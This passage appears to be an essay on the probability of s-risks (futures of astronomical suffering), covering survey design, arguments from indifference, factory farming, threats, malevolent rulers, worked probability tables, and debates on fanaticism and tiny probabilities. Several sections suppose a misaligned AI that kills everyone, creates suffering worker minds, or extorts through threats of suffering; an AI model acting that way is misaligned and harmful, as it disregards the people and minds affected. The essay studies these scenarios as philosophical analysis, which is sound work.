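A survey could avoid the problem of combined categories by asking respondents to divide 100% among four outcomes.

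| | Humanity survives | Humanity dies out |
|---|---|---|
| **Astronomical suffering** | For example, people prosper while vast numbers of digital minds suffer | For example, an AI kills everyone and then creates vast numbers of suffering minds |
| **No astronomical suffering** | For example, people and digital minds both live well | For example, an AI that feels nothing kills everyone and creates no other minds |

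The top row would give the probability of an s-risk, and the right-hand column would give the probability of extinction. Outcomes that involve both would count toward each probability.

The question would need to put a number on "astronomical". Respondents would have to guess the total if it were defined as "more than all suffering on Earth so far", so a set amount would be better, such as a trillion beings each in severe pain for a year. This would still require a rule for counting beings. Shiller points out that a single AI model on one group of chips might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends, which could count as one mind or a hundred. The question would also need to specify whether animals and very simple digital minds count, and by what date the suffering must occur.

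Whether an outcome is "worse than extinction" depends partly on values, so a survey could first ask respondents what they expect to happen, then ask whether it would be worse than extinction and what they value. Their answers could show whether two people disagree about what will happen or only about how bad it would be.

If a survey question assumes something, such as that digital minds will exist by 2040, respondents should also estimate how likely that assumption is. Otherwise, readers can't work out the overall probability from their answers.

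Respondents must also give their own probability. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. It then reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out the mistake, and an update quoted in *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* says the institute corrected its report. Asking people to predict one another's answers does help with questions about the far future, because organisers can reward accuracy without waiting centuries. Caviola and Saad based part of their participants' pay on such predictions, but they caution that someone might do well by guessing who else was in the sample, without understanding digital minds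 any better.

The last difficulty is that the probabilities may be very small. Karger and colleagues found that one group's estimates of extinction risk fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when respondents first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". A drop that large would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million. Grace knows of only one observation of this effect and doubts that it would often be so big. A survey on s-risks could test for this effect by giving each format to a random half of the respondents.

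## Are such outcomes too improbable to matter?

No survey has measured the probability of astronomical suffering, so people who call it high or low have to argue from what powerful agents will probably want, what they could gain by causing suffering, and who could stop them. Some of these arguments are about whether vast suffering will occur, and others are about whether happiness elsewhere would make up for it. The second question matters only if "s-risk" means an outcome worse than extinction.

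### Few agents want suffering

People usually expect such outcomes to be improbable because hardly anyone wants others to suffer for its own sake. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, compares the values of whoever controls the future with the values people today would hold after long reflection. The two could be parallel (both want the same things), orthogonal (future agents pursue things people today would consider neutral), or anti-parallel (future agents seek out exactly what people today would want to avoid). There are so many possible things to want that values which drift at random will almost certainly end up orthogonal rather than anti-parallel. And if future agents do reflect on morality, they will have more time for it than anyone has now, and probably a better understanding of other minds.

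The same reasoning applies to a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its designers intended. An AI that only wants paperclips has no interest in pain. Daniel agrees that people are very unlikely to build an AI whose ultimate goal is to create suffering. (An AI whose goals come out almost right may be a greater danger here than one with alien goals.)

But an indifferent agent can still do harm. Daniel thinks evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of the risk. The paperclip AI might create worker programs that learn from something like pain, as people learn not to touch a hot plate. Althaus and Gloor argue that an AI with no concern for suffering would accept any amount of it for the slightest benefit to its goals. They compare such an AI to natural selection, which is indifferent to wild animals and has caused widespread suffering among them.

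Natural selection shows that suffering on a very large scale doesn't require cruelty. It is weaker evidence about AI, because evolution could only modify existing nervous systems, whereas an AI could look for designs that feel nothing. Althaus and Gloor also grant that an indifferent process might create happy minds by accident. The probability of such outcomes therefore depends a good deal on whether suffering is useful.

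### Does technology make suffering unnecessary?

A forum writer argued in 2017 that people cause suffering out of laziness, not evil, when it is the easiest way to get what they want, and that technology keeps providing easier ways. Cars and trucks replaced horses and mules, and industrial machinery made slavery less necessary for creating wealth. Meat grown from cells may one day be cheaper than meat from factory farms. People will also pay a little to avoid cruelty. Some buy chocolate certified as slave-free, but nobody pays extra for chocolate that slaves produced. On this view, if avoiding cruelty keeps getting easier, suffering should keep declining.

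Factory farming is a counterexample, since technology made it possible. Chickens once had to go outside to avoid vitamin D deficiency. After chemists learned to make vitamins, farmers could keep chickens indoors for life, and antibiotics let them crowd the birds much more densely. Brauner and Grosse-Holz report that three to four farmed land animals and about 13 farmed fish are now alive for every human, and that 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, in conditions that probably make their lives not worth living. The people who developed these methods wanted cheap meat and had no wish to hurt animals.

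DiGiovanni sees a similar mechanism in slavery. Slaveholders wanted labour and gave no moral weight to the people who supplied it. Apart from deliberate punishments, they mostly did not aim to cause suffering.

These precedents are good evidence that ordinary aims can cause enormous harm as a by-product, but much weaker evidence about how often this happens, because people choose them for being so terrible. Both also involve biological bodies, as do the optimist's examples. Another forum writer made this point in reply to the argument from laziness. Trucks replaced horses because muscles are weak, and would have replaced them even if horses felt nothing. If suffering and inefficiency have gone together only because animals have physical limits, there is no reason to expect them to go together in digital minds.

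The first writer answered with the example of quicksort, a very efficient way to sort a list. Quicksort presumably involves no suffering, and a program that suffered while sorting would probably be slower. But the writer did not know whether this holds for more complicated tasks, and since 2017 had already grown more worried that suffering might be useful.

Someone who wants a faithful simulation of evolution, or a game whose characters react exactly as people would, may find that removing the suffering takes extra work or spoils the result. DiGiovanni thinks the risk for digital workers depends largely on how hard it is to design minds that suffer little or not at all. If this is very easy, this kind of s-risk is unlikely by default, but some agents won't bother if it is difficult or expensive.

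### Could a few altruists prevent it?

Trade and cooperation mainly protect those who have something to offer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect powerful agents to treat one another fairly well, partly because a civilisation that survives long enough to settle space must be good at cooperating. But they think powerless beings, such as sentient robots and simulated minds, could greatly outnumber the powerful. Such beings could not strike, vote or leave. Daniel worries that the first sentient AIs may be unable to communicate in language, so people might make them suffer without noticing. Today's language models can write fluently, but they learned from human text, so their claims to be content or in pain are weak evidence of how they feel, if they feel anything.

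The best reply is that protecting powerless beings may need only a little goodwill. If a contented worker costs almost the same as a miserable one, a designer who cares even slightly will choose the contented one. A minority that cares a lot could also pay everyone else to change. To use invented numbers, if painless designs would cost a civilisation 0.1% of its output and people who care about suffering control 1% of that output, they could pay the whole cost and keep nine tenths of their share.

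Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers a bargain of this general kind the most likely way to reach a very good future. Some people would come to hold roughly the right moral views, and they would trade with those who don't. In 2013, Paul Christiano gave a related reason for optimism, that the people who care most about the future will have a disproportionate influence on it. *Should we expect the future to be good* examines this argument.

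People who care about the distant future may not care about suffering, though. Someone who wants wilderness on every habitable planet, for example, would also spread the hunger and disease of wild animals. A bargain also requires several parties with power. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* lists an intense concentration of power among the things that could prevent a bargain, since a ruler who already controls everything has little reason to trade. DiGiovanni points out that civilisations in different star systems might also be too far apart to coordinate, so altruists in one could do little about cruelty in another.

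Estimates of future suffering can depend heavily on how altruistic future agents are assumed to be. An estimate linked to Brauner and Grosse-Holz's article assumes that they will spend 40 times as much on aims people today would endorse after reflection as on directly opposed aims. A critic argued on a forum that the ratio should be at most 10 to 1. That change alone reversed one of the estimate's conclusions, so that humanity would be expected to create more suffering in space than it relieved there.

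### Is happiness as cheap to produce as suffering?

Altruists could also create happiness on purpose. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think minds designed for extreme happiness or agony would produce far more feeling per unit of resources than minds designed for work. A modest amount of deliberately created happiness might outweigh the accidental suffering of a great many workers. They expect future agents to devote far more resources to creating happiness than to creating agony, so they think happiness will probably outweigh suffering overall. This assumes that happiness doesn't take many more resources to produce than agony.

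*Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (Shulman, 2012) compares two kinds of computer hardware, one that produces as much pleasure as possible per joule of energy and one that does the same for pain. Shulman called them hedonium and dolorium, terms that the EA Forum's *Hedonium* defines more broadly as arrangements of the universe's resources. With no reason to favour either, Shulman expects by default that the units of pleasure per joule from hedonium (H) equal the units of pain per joule from dolorium (D), or H = D.

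Many people feel that the worst pain is far more intense than the best pleasure. Animals may have evolved stronger pains than pleasures because a serious injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating brings a comparable gain. Someone designing a digital mind from scratch would not have to reproduce this imbalance.

If a civilisation spends h joules on hedonium, which yields H units of pleasure per joule, and s joules on dolorium, which yields D units of pain per joule, the balance is (H × h) − (D × s). If it spends 40 times as much energy on hedonium as on dolorium, the balance is positive as long as D is less than 40 times H. If D were 100 times H, the same civilisation would create two and a half times as much pain as pleasure.

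Knutsson replied in 2017 that it's unclear what a unit of pleasure or pain is. Nobody could say whether fear or pride takes more energy to produce without first deciding what counts as one unit of each, and pleasure and pain raise the same problem. One proposal is to use the smallest difference that a person can notice. But hardware that produced huge numbers of barely noticeable differences might not be suffering very badly in any sense that matters morally. Knutsson adds that Shulman's comparison leaves out the resources needed to invent the hardware, which could be lower for pain. And even if the totals per joule were equal, the worst pain could be more intense than the best pleasure.

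The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* questions whether the greatest happiness can match the worst suffering. On some views, pleasure is only the absence of pain or unmet need, so nothing better than perfect contentment could exist to balance the worst agony. Althaus and Gloor argue that many people want more from a good future than pleasant sensations, such as real relationships and achievements, whereas pain alone is enough to make a future bad. There may therefore be more ways to create something terrible by accident than something wonderful. However, a good that is complicated to specify does not necessarily take much energy to produce.

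Symmetry is a reasonable starting point if the units make sense, but it rests mostly on the lack of any known reason for a difference. Choices about measurement can matter even for familiar creatures. Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a rough model of a future in which today's mix of humans and animals spreads through space. The total came out positive when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, and negative when they used the square root of that number. (With square roots, a brain with 10,000 times as many neurons counts for only 100 times as much, so small animals matter more.)

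Even if Shulman is right, the energy argument shows only that suffering is less likely to outweigh happiness, not that it is less likely to occur.

### Malevolent rulers and threats

Although few people want to cause suffering, those who do might be unusually likely to gain power. DiGiovanni cites research on four traits that tend to occur together: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. A person with all four may enjoy cruelty and be good at gaining the power to inflict it. If such a person used AI to make their rule permanent, the cruelty could continue indefinitely.

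Such cruelty could also reach far more victims than any past tyrant's. Daniel's talk retells an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which an operator wants a digital copy of a woman to run a smart home. When the copy refuses, the operator speeds up time for it, so that it spends months in solitary confinement while only a few seconds pass for him. If digital minds can suffer, someone with enough computers could do this to billions of copies.

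However, the correlation between the traits doesn't show how many rulers are sadists, and a sadist would still need lasting control and a desire for victims on an astronomical scale. Scott Alexander's point that a secure dictator would have little practical reason for brutality also applies. Retribution is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require an unusual personality. Many people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation requires. A ruler with that belief and almost unlimited means could make punishments extremely long. DiGiovanni adds that AI systems might also become vengeful if training rewards vengefulness or if they imitate human writing.

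Conflict could lead to suffering that neither side wants. A threat to create suffering works only against someone who cares about suffering, so compassion, which helps to prevent accidental harm, also gives an extortionist something to exploit. The extortionist's calculation is simple. Suppose a successful threat gains G, carrying out a failed one costs c, and the target gives in with probability q. If the extortionist has committed to carrying out failed threats, making one pays on average when

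q × G > (1 − q) × c.

If G is 100 and c is 5, the threat is worthwhile whenever the target gives in more than about 5% of the time. An extortionist who succeeds 10% of the time would come out ahead despite carrying out nine threats in ten. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why digital suffering that takes few resources to create is worrying, since a low c makes threats worthwhile even when they are unlikely to succeed.

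There is no incentive to threaten a target known never to give in, and carrying out a failed threat benefits nobody. Capable agents should also be good at finding compromises that leave both sides better off. Yet people go to war even though both sides would almost always have done better under some peace agreement made beforehand. Each side may overestimate its own strength or doubt that the other will keep its promises, and DiGiovanni argues that the same causes of conflict would apply to very capable AI systems. Forethought warns that threats may be quite hard to prevent, and that the future could otherwise end up worse than nothing.

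A single AI or government that controlled everything on Earth would have no rivals there. Tomasik reports Caspar Oesterheld's suggestion that it might still fear competition from aliens, and so rush to build more powerful successors without being able to check their goals.

### A worked example

Althaus and Gloor point out that vast suffering could arise in any of these ways. Even if each one is improbable, the chance that at least one happens may be fairly high. People tend to underestimate such combined probabilities, and in psychological studies they have sometimes rated "A or B" as less likely than A alone.

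The table below shows how the arithmetic works, using illustrative numbers that nobody has proposed as estimates. The first four rows describe one route, in which people or AI systems neglect the welfare of digital minds. Each percentage is conditional on the steps above it having happened. "Severe outcome" means severe suffering that far exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far.

| | Sceptical | Middle | Worried |
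|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale space settlement or computation | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Digital minds that can suffer | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Neglect of their welfare | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Severe outcome | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| **Neglect route: all four steps** | **0.02%** | **2%** | **22%** |
| Each of three other routes (conflict, malevolence, something unforeseen) | 0.01% | 1% | 11% |
| **At least one route, if all are independent** | **0.05%** | **4.9%** | **46%** |
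| **At least one route, if all share the first two steps** | **0.05%** | **4.7%** | **41%** |

In the middle column, the neglect route has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 2%. Halving all four inputs would divide this by 16. The sceptical and worried columns differ by at most a factor of ten on any step, but by a factor of more than 1,000 in their results for the neglect route.

The estimate also depends on the number of steps. Four steps at 70% each give 24%, and eight give 6%. Someone who splits a scenario into many steps can unintentionally make it look improbable, unless they raise the probabilities of later steps to account for the earlier ones having happened.

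If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to astronomical suffering is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ),

where each p is the probability of one route. In the middle column this gives 1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99), or about 4.9%. When the probabilities are small, the answer is close to their sum. Ten routes at 5% each give 40%, which supports Althaus and Gloor's point, but ten routes at 0.1% each give only 1%. Adding routes can never multiply the probability of the likeliest one by more than the number of routes, so it cannot rescue a scenario whose every version is extremely improbable.

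The routes are also not really independent, because most of them require both large-scale computing and digital minds that can suffer. In the middle column, the chance of both is 50% × 50% = 25%. If both happen, the neglect route has an 8% chance and each of the others 4%, so the chance of at least one is about 19%. Multiplying by 25% gives 4.7%, barely less than the estimate that treats the routes as independent.

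Correlation matters more when there are many routes with higher probabilities. Suppose ten routes each have a 5% chance of occurring, and all depend on one condition that has a 10% chance of being true. If the condition held, each route would have a 50% chance, and at least one would almost certainly occur. But the overall chance of at least one occurring could not exceed 10%, compared with 40% if the routes were independent. If all ten always happened together, that chance would be just 5%. Some routes may exclude one another, since an AI that has defeated every rival cannot also be in a long conflict with them. In that case, the formula for independent routes gives a slightly low estimate.

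Even the sceptical total is 1 in 2,000. People regularly take precautions against less likely disasters, so calling this risk "too improbable to matter" could only mean that other risks deserve the effort more. A harsher sceptic could assign 20% to large-scale computing, 1% to digital minds that can suffer, 10% to neglect and 0.1% to a severe outcome, which would give the neglect route a probability of only 1 in 5 million.

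Daniel denies that concern about s-risks is like Pascal's wager, the argument that hell is so terrible that people should try to avoid it however unlikely it is. He argues that known technologies and evidence about how agents behave support a non-negligible probability. That defence works against someone who has never considered the evidence, but not against someone who has and still puts the probability at 1 in 5 million.

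### What separates the high estimates from the low ones?

Daniel argues that s-risks and AI-related extinction depend on the same technology. This supports high probabilities for large-scale computing and perhaps for digital minds, the first two steps in the example, but it gives little evidence about how powerful agents would treat those minds.

80,000 Hours, which calls s-risks much less likely than extinction, doesn't seem to dispute the first two steps much either. It expects technology to keep advancing if humanity survives, considers space settlement likely at some point, and notes that people almost completely disregard the welfare of nonhuman animals. It gives s-risks a low probability for reasons that concern the neglect and severity steps: there may be strong incentives to prevent such disasters, and agents generally seek happiness and avoid suffering.

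Much of the gap comes from different definitions of "severe". In the middle column, the first three steps have a combined probability of 10%. Suppose neglect on this scale has an 80% chance of causing more suffering than Earth has ever seen, but only a 2% chance of making the future worse than extinction, because most such futures also contain a great deal of happiness. Someone with these estimates would put the probability of an s-risk at 8% under the historical definition and 0.2% under the narrow one. If they also gave extinction a 5% chance, they would consider an s-risk more likely than extinction under the historical definition and 25 times less likely under the narrow one.

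Under an even stricter standard, s-risks look less likely still. One forum commenter guessed that they are about 100 times less likely than existential catastrophes, counting only "optimized suffering", meaning minds designed to suffer as much as possible. The commenter thought that even someone concerned only with suffering should disregard anything less. By that standard, factory farming and slavery are poor precedents, and conflict was the only proposed cause that seemed to the commenter to make sense. DiGiovanni, who argues for prioritizing s-risks, also accepts that the *worst* ones seem much less likely than extinction.

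Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, since Daniel also had outcomes worse than extinction in mind. The rest is mostly about whether powerful agents would give up even a little to prevent the suffering of minds that cannot bargain, and whether the happiness they created would outweigh the suffering they allowed. Althaus and Gloor expect more happiness than suffering in the future on average, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. But they reject the million-to-one ratio of happiness to suffering some effective altruists have suggested to them, because such confidence would require far more evidence than anyone has. They also think much of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely but wonderful futures, so the typical future could be much worse than the average.

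## Are the scenarios too speculative to be given a probability at all?

Some critics would object to inventing percentages at all, as the worked example did. They may think that no figure for astronomical suffering has any basis, whether 5% or something lower, since nobody has observed a galaxy-wide civilisation or a dictatorship that lasted a million years.

Philosophers distinguish risk, where people know the odds, as with dice, from uncertainty, where they don't. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, draws this distinction when criticising a model of existential risk from AI that has several layers of protection. Grossi also argues that, on that model, someone with no reason to favour one probability over another should arrive at a higher chance of catastrophe than they might first suppose, so ignorance doesn't obviously justify a low estimate. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*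 explains that many philosophers would respond to such thin evidence with a range, such as 10% to 80%.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that strong claims about the far future should start with a very low probability. He criticizes longtermism, roughly the view that effects on the far future should largely decide what people do today. *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (Thorstad, 2025) describes how longtermists respond when a critic says that one of their claims is implausible to begin with and lacks supporting evidence. They reply, without directly disputing either point, that the claim surely deserves some nontrivial probability, and that this is all they need because so much is at stake.

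The most disputed claim is the "time of perils" hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. If the risk stayed high, preventing extinction once would only postpone it. In the versions that make the future look most valuable, the risk often starts at 10–20% this century, drops by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stays low without exception for a million or a billion years. Thorstad doesn't think it's obvious that this combination deserves a probability of 1%, or even 10^-15 (one in a quadrillion).

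Thorstad compares speculation about the future to Pascal's wager. Anyone who recommends believing in God because God might reward believers forever has to deal with other possible gods, such as one who sends believers to hell for fun. People could keep naming gods indefinitely, so they eventually have to argue about which ones are likelier. Thorstad invents possible futures in the same way. In the "time of carols", everyone is tied up and has to listen to endless Christmas carols. In the "time of Carol", a dictator named Carol tortures all living beings for a very long time.

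Thorstad would readily give the carols scenario a probability below 10^-100. The dictator scenario would be an s-risk even in the narrow sense of a future worse than extinction. Thorstad calls it implausible too, but doesn't give it a probability, so quoting 10^-100 as Thorstad's estimate for an s-risk would be a mistake.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect low probabilities. The probabilities of mutually exclusive hypotheses can't add up to more than 1, so at most a hundred of them can have a probability of 1% or more. People can describe far more than a hundred incompatible futures, so most of those must have probabilities below 1%.

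### Does the objection apply to s-risks?

People who worry about s-risks share some of the assumptions Thorstad doubts, although Thorstad is not writing about s-risks specifically. S-risks generally require a very large future, and the worst ones require a long one.

The dictator example makes s-risks look less probable than they are, because it is about one named person. Suppose a million people might some day be in a position to seize permanent control of the world, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so and then torturing everyone. Since only one of them can succeed, the probabilities add up to 1 in 1,000. The carols example would remain extremely improbable even if we added up its variations, since a trillion of them at 10^-100 each total only 10^-88.

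The s-risk category needs more in its favour than breadth. S-risk researchers offer three reasons: people have neglected farmed animals for profit, threats can be effective, and many people want wrongdoers to suffer. These reasons give a probability estimate some basis, but they are much better evidence that powerful agents may mistreat weak ones than of how far the mistreatment would go. The treatment of chickens on farms, for example, is little evidence about whether mistreatment will ever reach 10^30 beings.

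Daniel comes closer to what Thorstad criticises when arguing that people who worry about AI but not about s-risks bear the burden of proof. Thorstad places that burden on whoever makes the strong claim about the future, which here would usually be Daniel.

### Chappell's reply

Thorstad was responding in part to the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, who argued in *Rule high stakes in, not out* (2025) that critics of longtermism tend to reason from their single best guess about the future. Suppose someone assigns 99% probability to a model on which little is at stake and 1% to one on which the stakes are enormous. The second model will usually dominate the expected value. To argue that the stakes are low, a critic would therefore have to show that the second model is vanishingly improbable, not just probably false.

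If an s-risk would have 10^50 victims, then at a probability of 1% the expected number of victims is 10^48. At 10^-15 it is 10^35, which is still 10^25 times the number of people alive today, so the argument holds even if the probability is far below 1%. But below 10^-50 the expected number of victims is less than one, and at 10^-100 it is 10^-50. The calculation is therefore no use to someone who will say only that the probability is between 10^-100 and 1%.

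Chappell has good reason to distrust the smallest probabilities. Toby Ord and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that when an argument yields a tiny probability, the chance that the argument is flawed may be much larger. The previous section's harsh sceptic put the chance that neglect of digital minds leads to an s-risk at 1 in 5 million. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the sceptic is wrong and the middle estimate of 2% is correct. The overall probability is then about 1% × 2%, or 1 in 5,000, a thousand times the sceptic's figure. Anyone defending a probability of 10^-100 for a whole category of futures has to be almost impossibly sure of their reasoning.

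None of this shows whether 1% is reasonable, and Chappell doesn't claim that it does. In a comment under Thorstad's post, Chappell says that Thorstad misread the essay, which used the numbers as illustrations and wasn't meant to persuade people who consider the probability negligible. The essay allows for vanishingly low credences when people sincerely think them warranted. In *X-risk agnosticism*, Chappell leans towards a 1% existential risk but describes such figures as "basically made-up numbers". The two philosophers disagree mainly about which scenarios are credible, which expected value calculations can't settle.

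A commenter on Chappell's essay argued that both sides must be overconfident about something, because anyone who gives the time of perils a 10% chance must believe that extinction would be almost impossible in some later century. The commenter withdrew the objection after realising that the risk could fall gradually and still leave a decent chance of a very long future.

The same mathematics applies to a cruel regime. If it has a constant 1% chance of collapsing each century, its chance of lasting a million years is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10^-44. Now suppose that regimes get harder to topple the longer they last, so that the chance of collapse is 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. The chance of surviving N centuries is

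(1/2) × (2/3) × (3/4) × … × (N/(N + 1)) = 1/(N + 1),

which for a million years is about 1 in 10,000. This regime is far more fragile at the start, yet it is vastly more likely to last. Someone who finds a million-year tyranny absurd and someone who finds it merely unlikely may differ only on whether power becomes more secure with age.

Chappell makes one exception, for cases where another credible scenario reverses the stakes. If a huge future population is as likely to be miserable as happy, and happiness and suffering count equally, its size gives no reason to want it to exist. S-risks can therefore weaken the argument for preventing extinction. The stakes of an s-risk itself are harder to reverse, because a chance of vast happiness elsewhere doesn't make preventing vast suffering less valuable. They would reverse if the preventive work were as likely to add to suffering as to reduce it,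 but that is the problem of cluelessness.

Thorstad also warns that longtermists can't keep asking for nontrivial probabilities, as they do for the size of the future, the fall in risk, and the moral and decision theories on which their conclusion depends. If an argument needs eight claims, each with a probability of 1% given the ones before, the probability that all eight are true is 10^-16, or one in ten quadrillion. With 10^50 victims at stake, the expected number of victims is 10^34, so a person who follows expected value will still act.

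### Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

Philosophers call this willingness to act on any odds, however long, fanaticism. Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) defines it as the claim that for any tiny probability ε and any finite value v, some finite value V is large enough that a chance ε of V is better than v for certain. Expected value theory implies this whenever value has no upper limit, because V only has to be larger than v/ε. A negative fanatic, who applies the same reasoning to bad outcomes, would let a billion people suffer for certain to remove a 10^-100 chance of the same suffering for more than 10^109 people.

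The best-known case against fanaticism is Pascal's mugging. In the version in philosopher Petra Kosonen's *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, a stranger asks for a small sum of money and offers in return to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion happy days in the seventh dimension. If the target thinks there is even a 10^-15 chance that this is true, the offer is worth a thousand happy days on average. If the target is more doubtful, the stranger can promise more. Almost everybody thinks it would be foolish to pay.

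One way to justify refusing the stranger's offer is to find larger promises less believable. If a promise ten times larger is more than ten times less likely to be kept, raising the offer lowers its expected value. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog objects to applying this idea to the size of the future. The objection seems right about how many minds could exist, though it doesn't settle how many would suffer. A mugger can name any number, but how many minds a galaxy could support depends on physics and engineering, and there is no general reason why 10^40 minds should be ten times less probable than 10^39.

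Many effective altruists are wary of such reasoning too. *Effective altruism's implicit epistemology* describes a rule of thumb that an argument has probably gone wrong if its conclusion is both speculative and fanatical.

### Can people simply ignore tiny probabilities?

A more drastic response is to treat any outcome below some threshold of probability as impossible. Bradley Monton defends this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), arguing that people who always maximise expected utility will in some situations almost certainly end up poor and close to death for no good reason. (Monton argues against fanaticism, although Thorstad's post describes his paper as a defence of it.) Wilkinson reports that Monton also argues that long shots pay off only over a great many repetitions, and people live only once. Wilkinson replies that this is more convincing for a person's own welfare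 than for morality, since how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by many people.

The proposed thresholds vary enormously. Kosonen explains that the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because that was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, a risk that sensible people ignore. Condorcet chose a more exact figure for a similar reason. Monton thinks the threshold is subjective within reason. The table shows what each threshold would mean for three possible probabilities of an s-risk.

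| Proposed by | Ignore anything below | 1% | 1 in 5 million | 10^-15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | Counts | Ignored | Ignored |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | Counts | Ignored | Ignored |
| Borel | 1 in 1 million | Counts | Ignored | Ignored |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | Counts | Counts | Counts |

A threshold also requires a rule for what counts as a single outcome. Kosonen points out that a pandemic that wipes out humanity between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055 is extremely improbable, and so is one an hour later. Someone who ignored each hour separately would ignore the whole risk. An s-risk sceptic could make the same mistake by dividing s-risks into scenarios that each involve a particular named dictator, then ignoring each scenario.

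Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, suggest, but don't endorse, a repair they call tail discounting. It ranks outcomes from worst to best, rather than looking at them one at a time, and ignores the two ends except to break ties. An outcome belongs to the bad end if the chance of getting *that or anything worse* is below the threshold.

Tail discounting treats s-risks more harshly than extinction. Kosonen argues that extinction would probably still count under tail discounting, even if it were very improbable, provided that there were a large enough chance of something worse. The worst outcomes have no similar protection, because nothing is worse than them. Suppose the threshold is 1 in a million, extinction has a 5% chance, and everything worse than extinction has a combined chance of 1 in 5 million. Extinction would then count, but s-risks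 in the narrow sense would be ignored entirely.

### The price of each view

Rejecting fanaticism also has drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a person on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers their probability by only 0.1%, so each looks well worth making. The person makes 50,000 trades and dies that night, holding a ticket that had a less than 1 in 10^21 chance of giving them 10^50,000 years.

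Beckstead and Thomas prove that there are only three ways to respond. On a "reckless" theory, which is close to what Wilkinson calls fanatical, a tiny chance of a large enough payoff is better than any certain good. On a "timid" theory, one of the trades is not worth making, so no increase in the payoff, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability. The third response is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

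They find timidity troubling partly because, if it rests on an upper limit to how good things can get, rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty could have trivial value merely because wonderful things had happened in remote galaxies long ago. Wilkinson makes a similar argument about ancient Egypt and defends it against later critics in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. Wilkinson also doubts that people's intuitions about small probabilities are very reliable, since subjects in one experiment would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss.

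Beckstead and Thomas consider timidity about *bad* outcomes especially implausible. Each extra year of a terrible life doesn't seem to matter less than the one before, so it is hard to believe in a limit on how bad things can get. Tail discounting is no more plausible. With a threshold of 1 in a million, it would favour a trillion years of torture at a probability just below the threshold over a single day of torture at a probability just above it. Many people who would ignore a tiny chance of paradise would find that choice monstrous.

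But recklessness also has problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that, given weak assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. The equivalent for negative recklessness is that any chance of infinite suffering would outweigh every finite harm, including any finite s-risk. Reckless theories must also either accept that a gamble can be better than every one of its possible results or give up an even more basic principle. According to a summary of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, he suggests a middle position called permissivism, on which some preferences are incomplete and a person doesn't have to be either fanatical or opposed to fanaticism.

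Since every position has serious costs, it would be unwise to make the case for working on s-risks depend on a probability like 10^-15.

### Do advocates of s-risk work need tiny probabilities?

Advocates of reducing s-risks mostly don't claim that the probabilities are tiny. If extinction from AI has a chance of a few per cent, the comparisons with extinction made by Daniel, Sotala and Gloor put s-risks well above even Buffon's threshold, so worrying about them doesn't require fanaticism. The argument is weakest on whether these estimates are sound. An advocate who answers doubts about them by saying that one in a quadrillion would be enough is making a different argument, with all the problems of fanaticism.

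Even if an s-risk is not very improbable, the chance that one person's work prevents it can be tiny. Suppose an s-risk has a 5% chance of happening and everyone working on it could together cut that by one hundredth, to 4.95%. That gives them a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing it. If a thousand people contribute equally, each person's share of that chance is 1 in 2 million, which is below Borel's threshold.

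Kosonen considers this the strongest way to use small probabilities against longtermism, but doesn't accept it. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, and each of many defence systems had only a tiny chance of hitting it, operators who ignored tiny chances would all do nothing and the asteroid would strike. Under a sensible rule, each operator would consider what the group can do. Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, say that a plausible probability of a well-spent billion dollars averting an existential catastrophe from AI is at least 1 in 100,000. They note that cyclists wear helmets against a risk of 1 in a million. Their figure doesn't apply to s-risks, because both the size of the risk and the effect of spending are even less certain.

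### What evidence could change the estimates?

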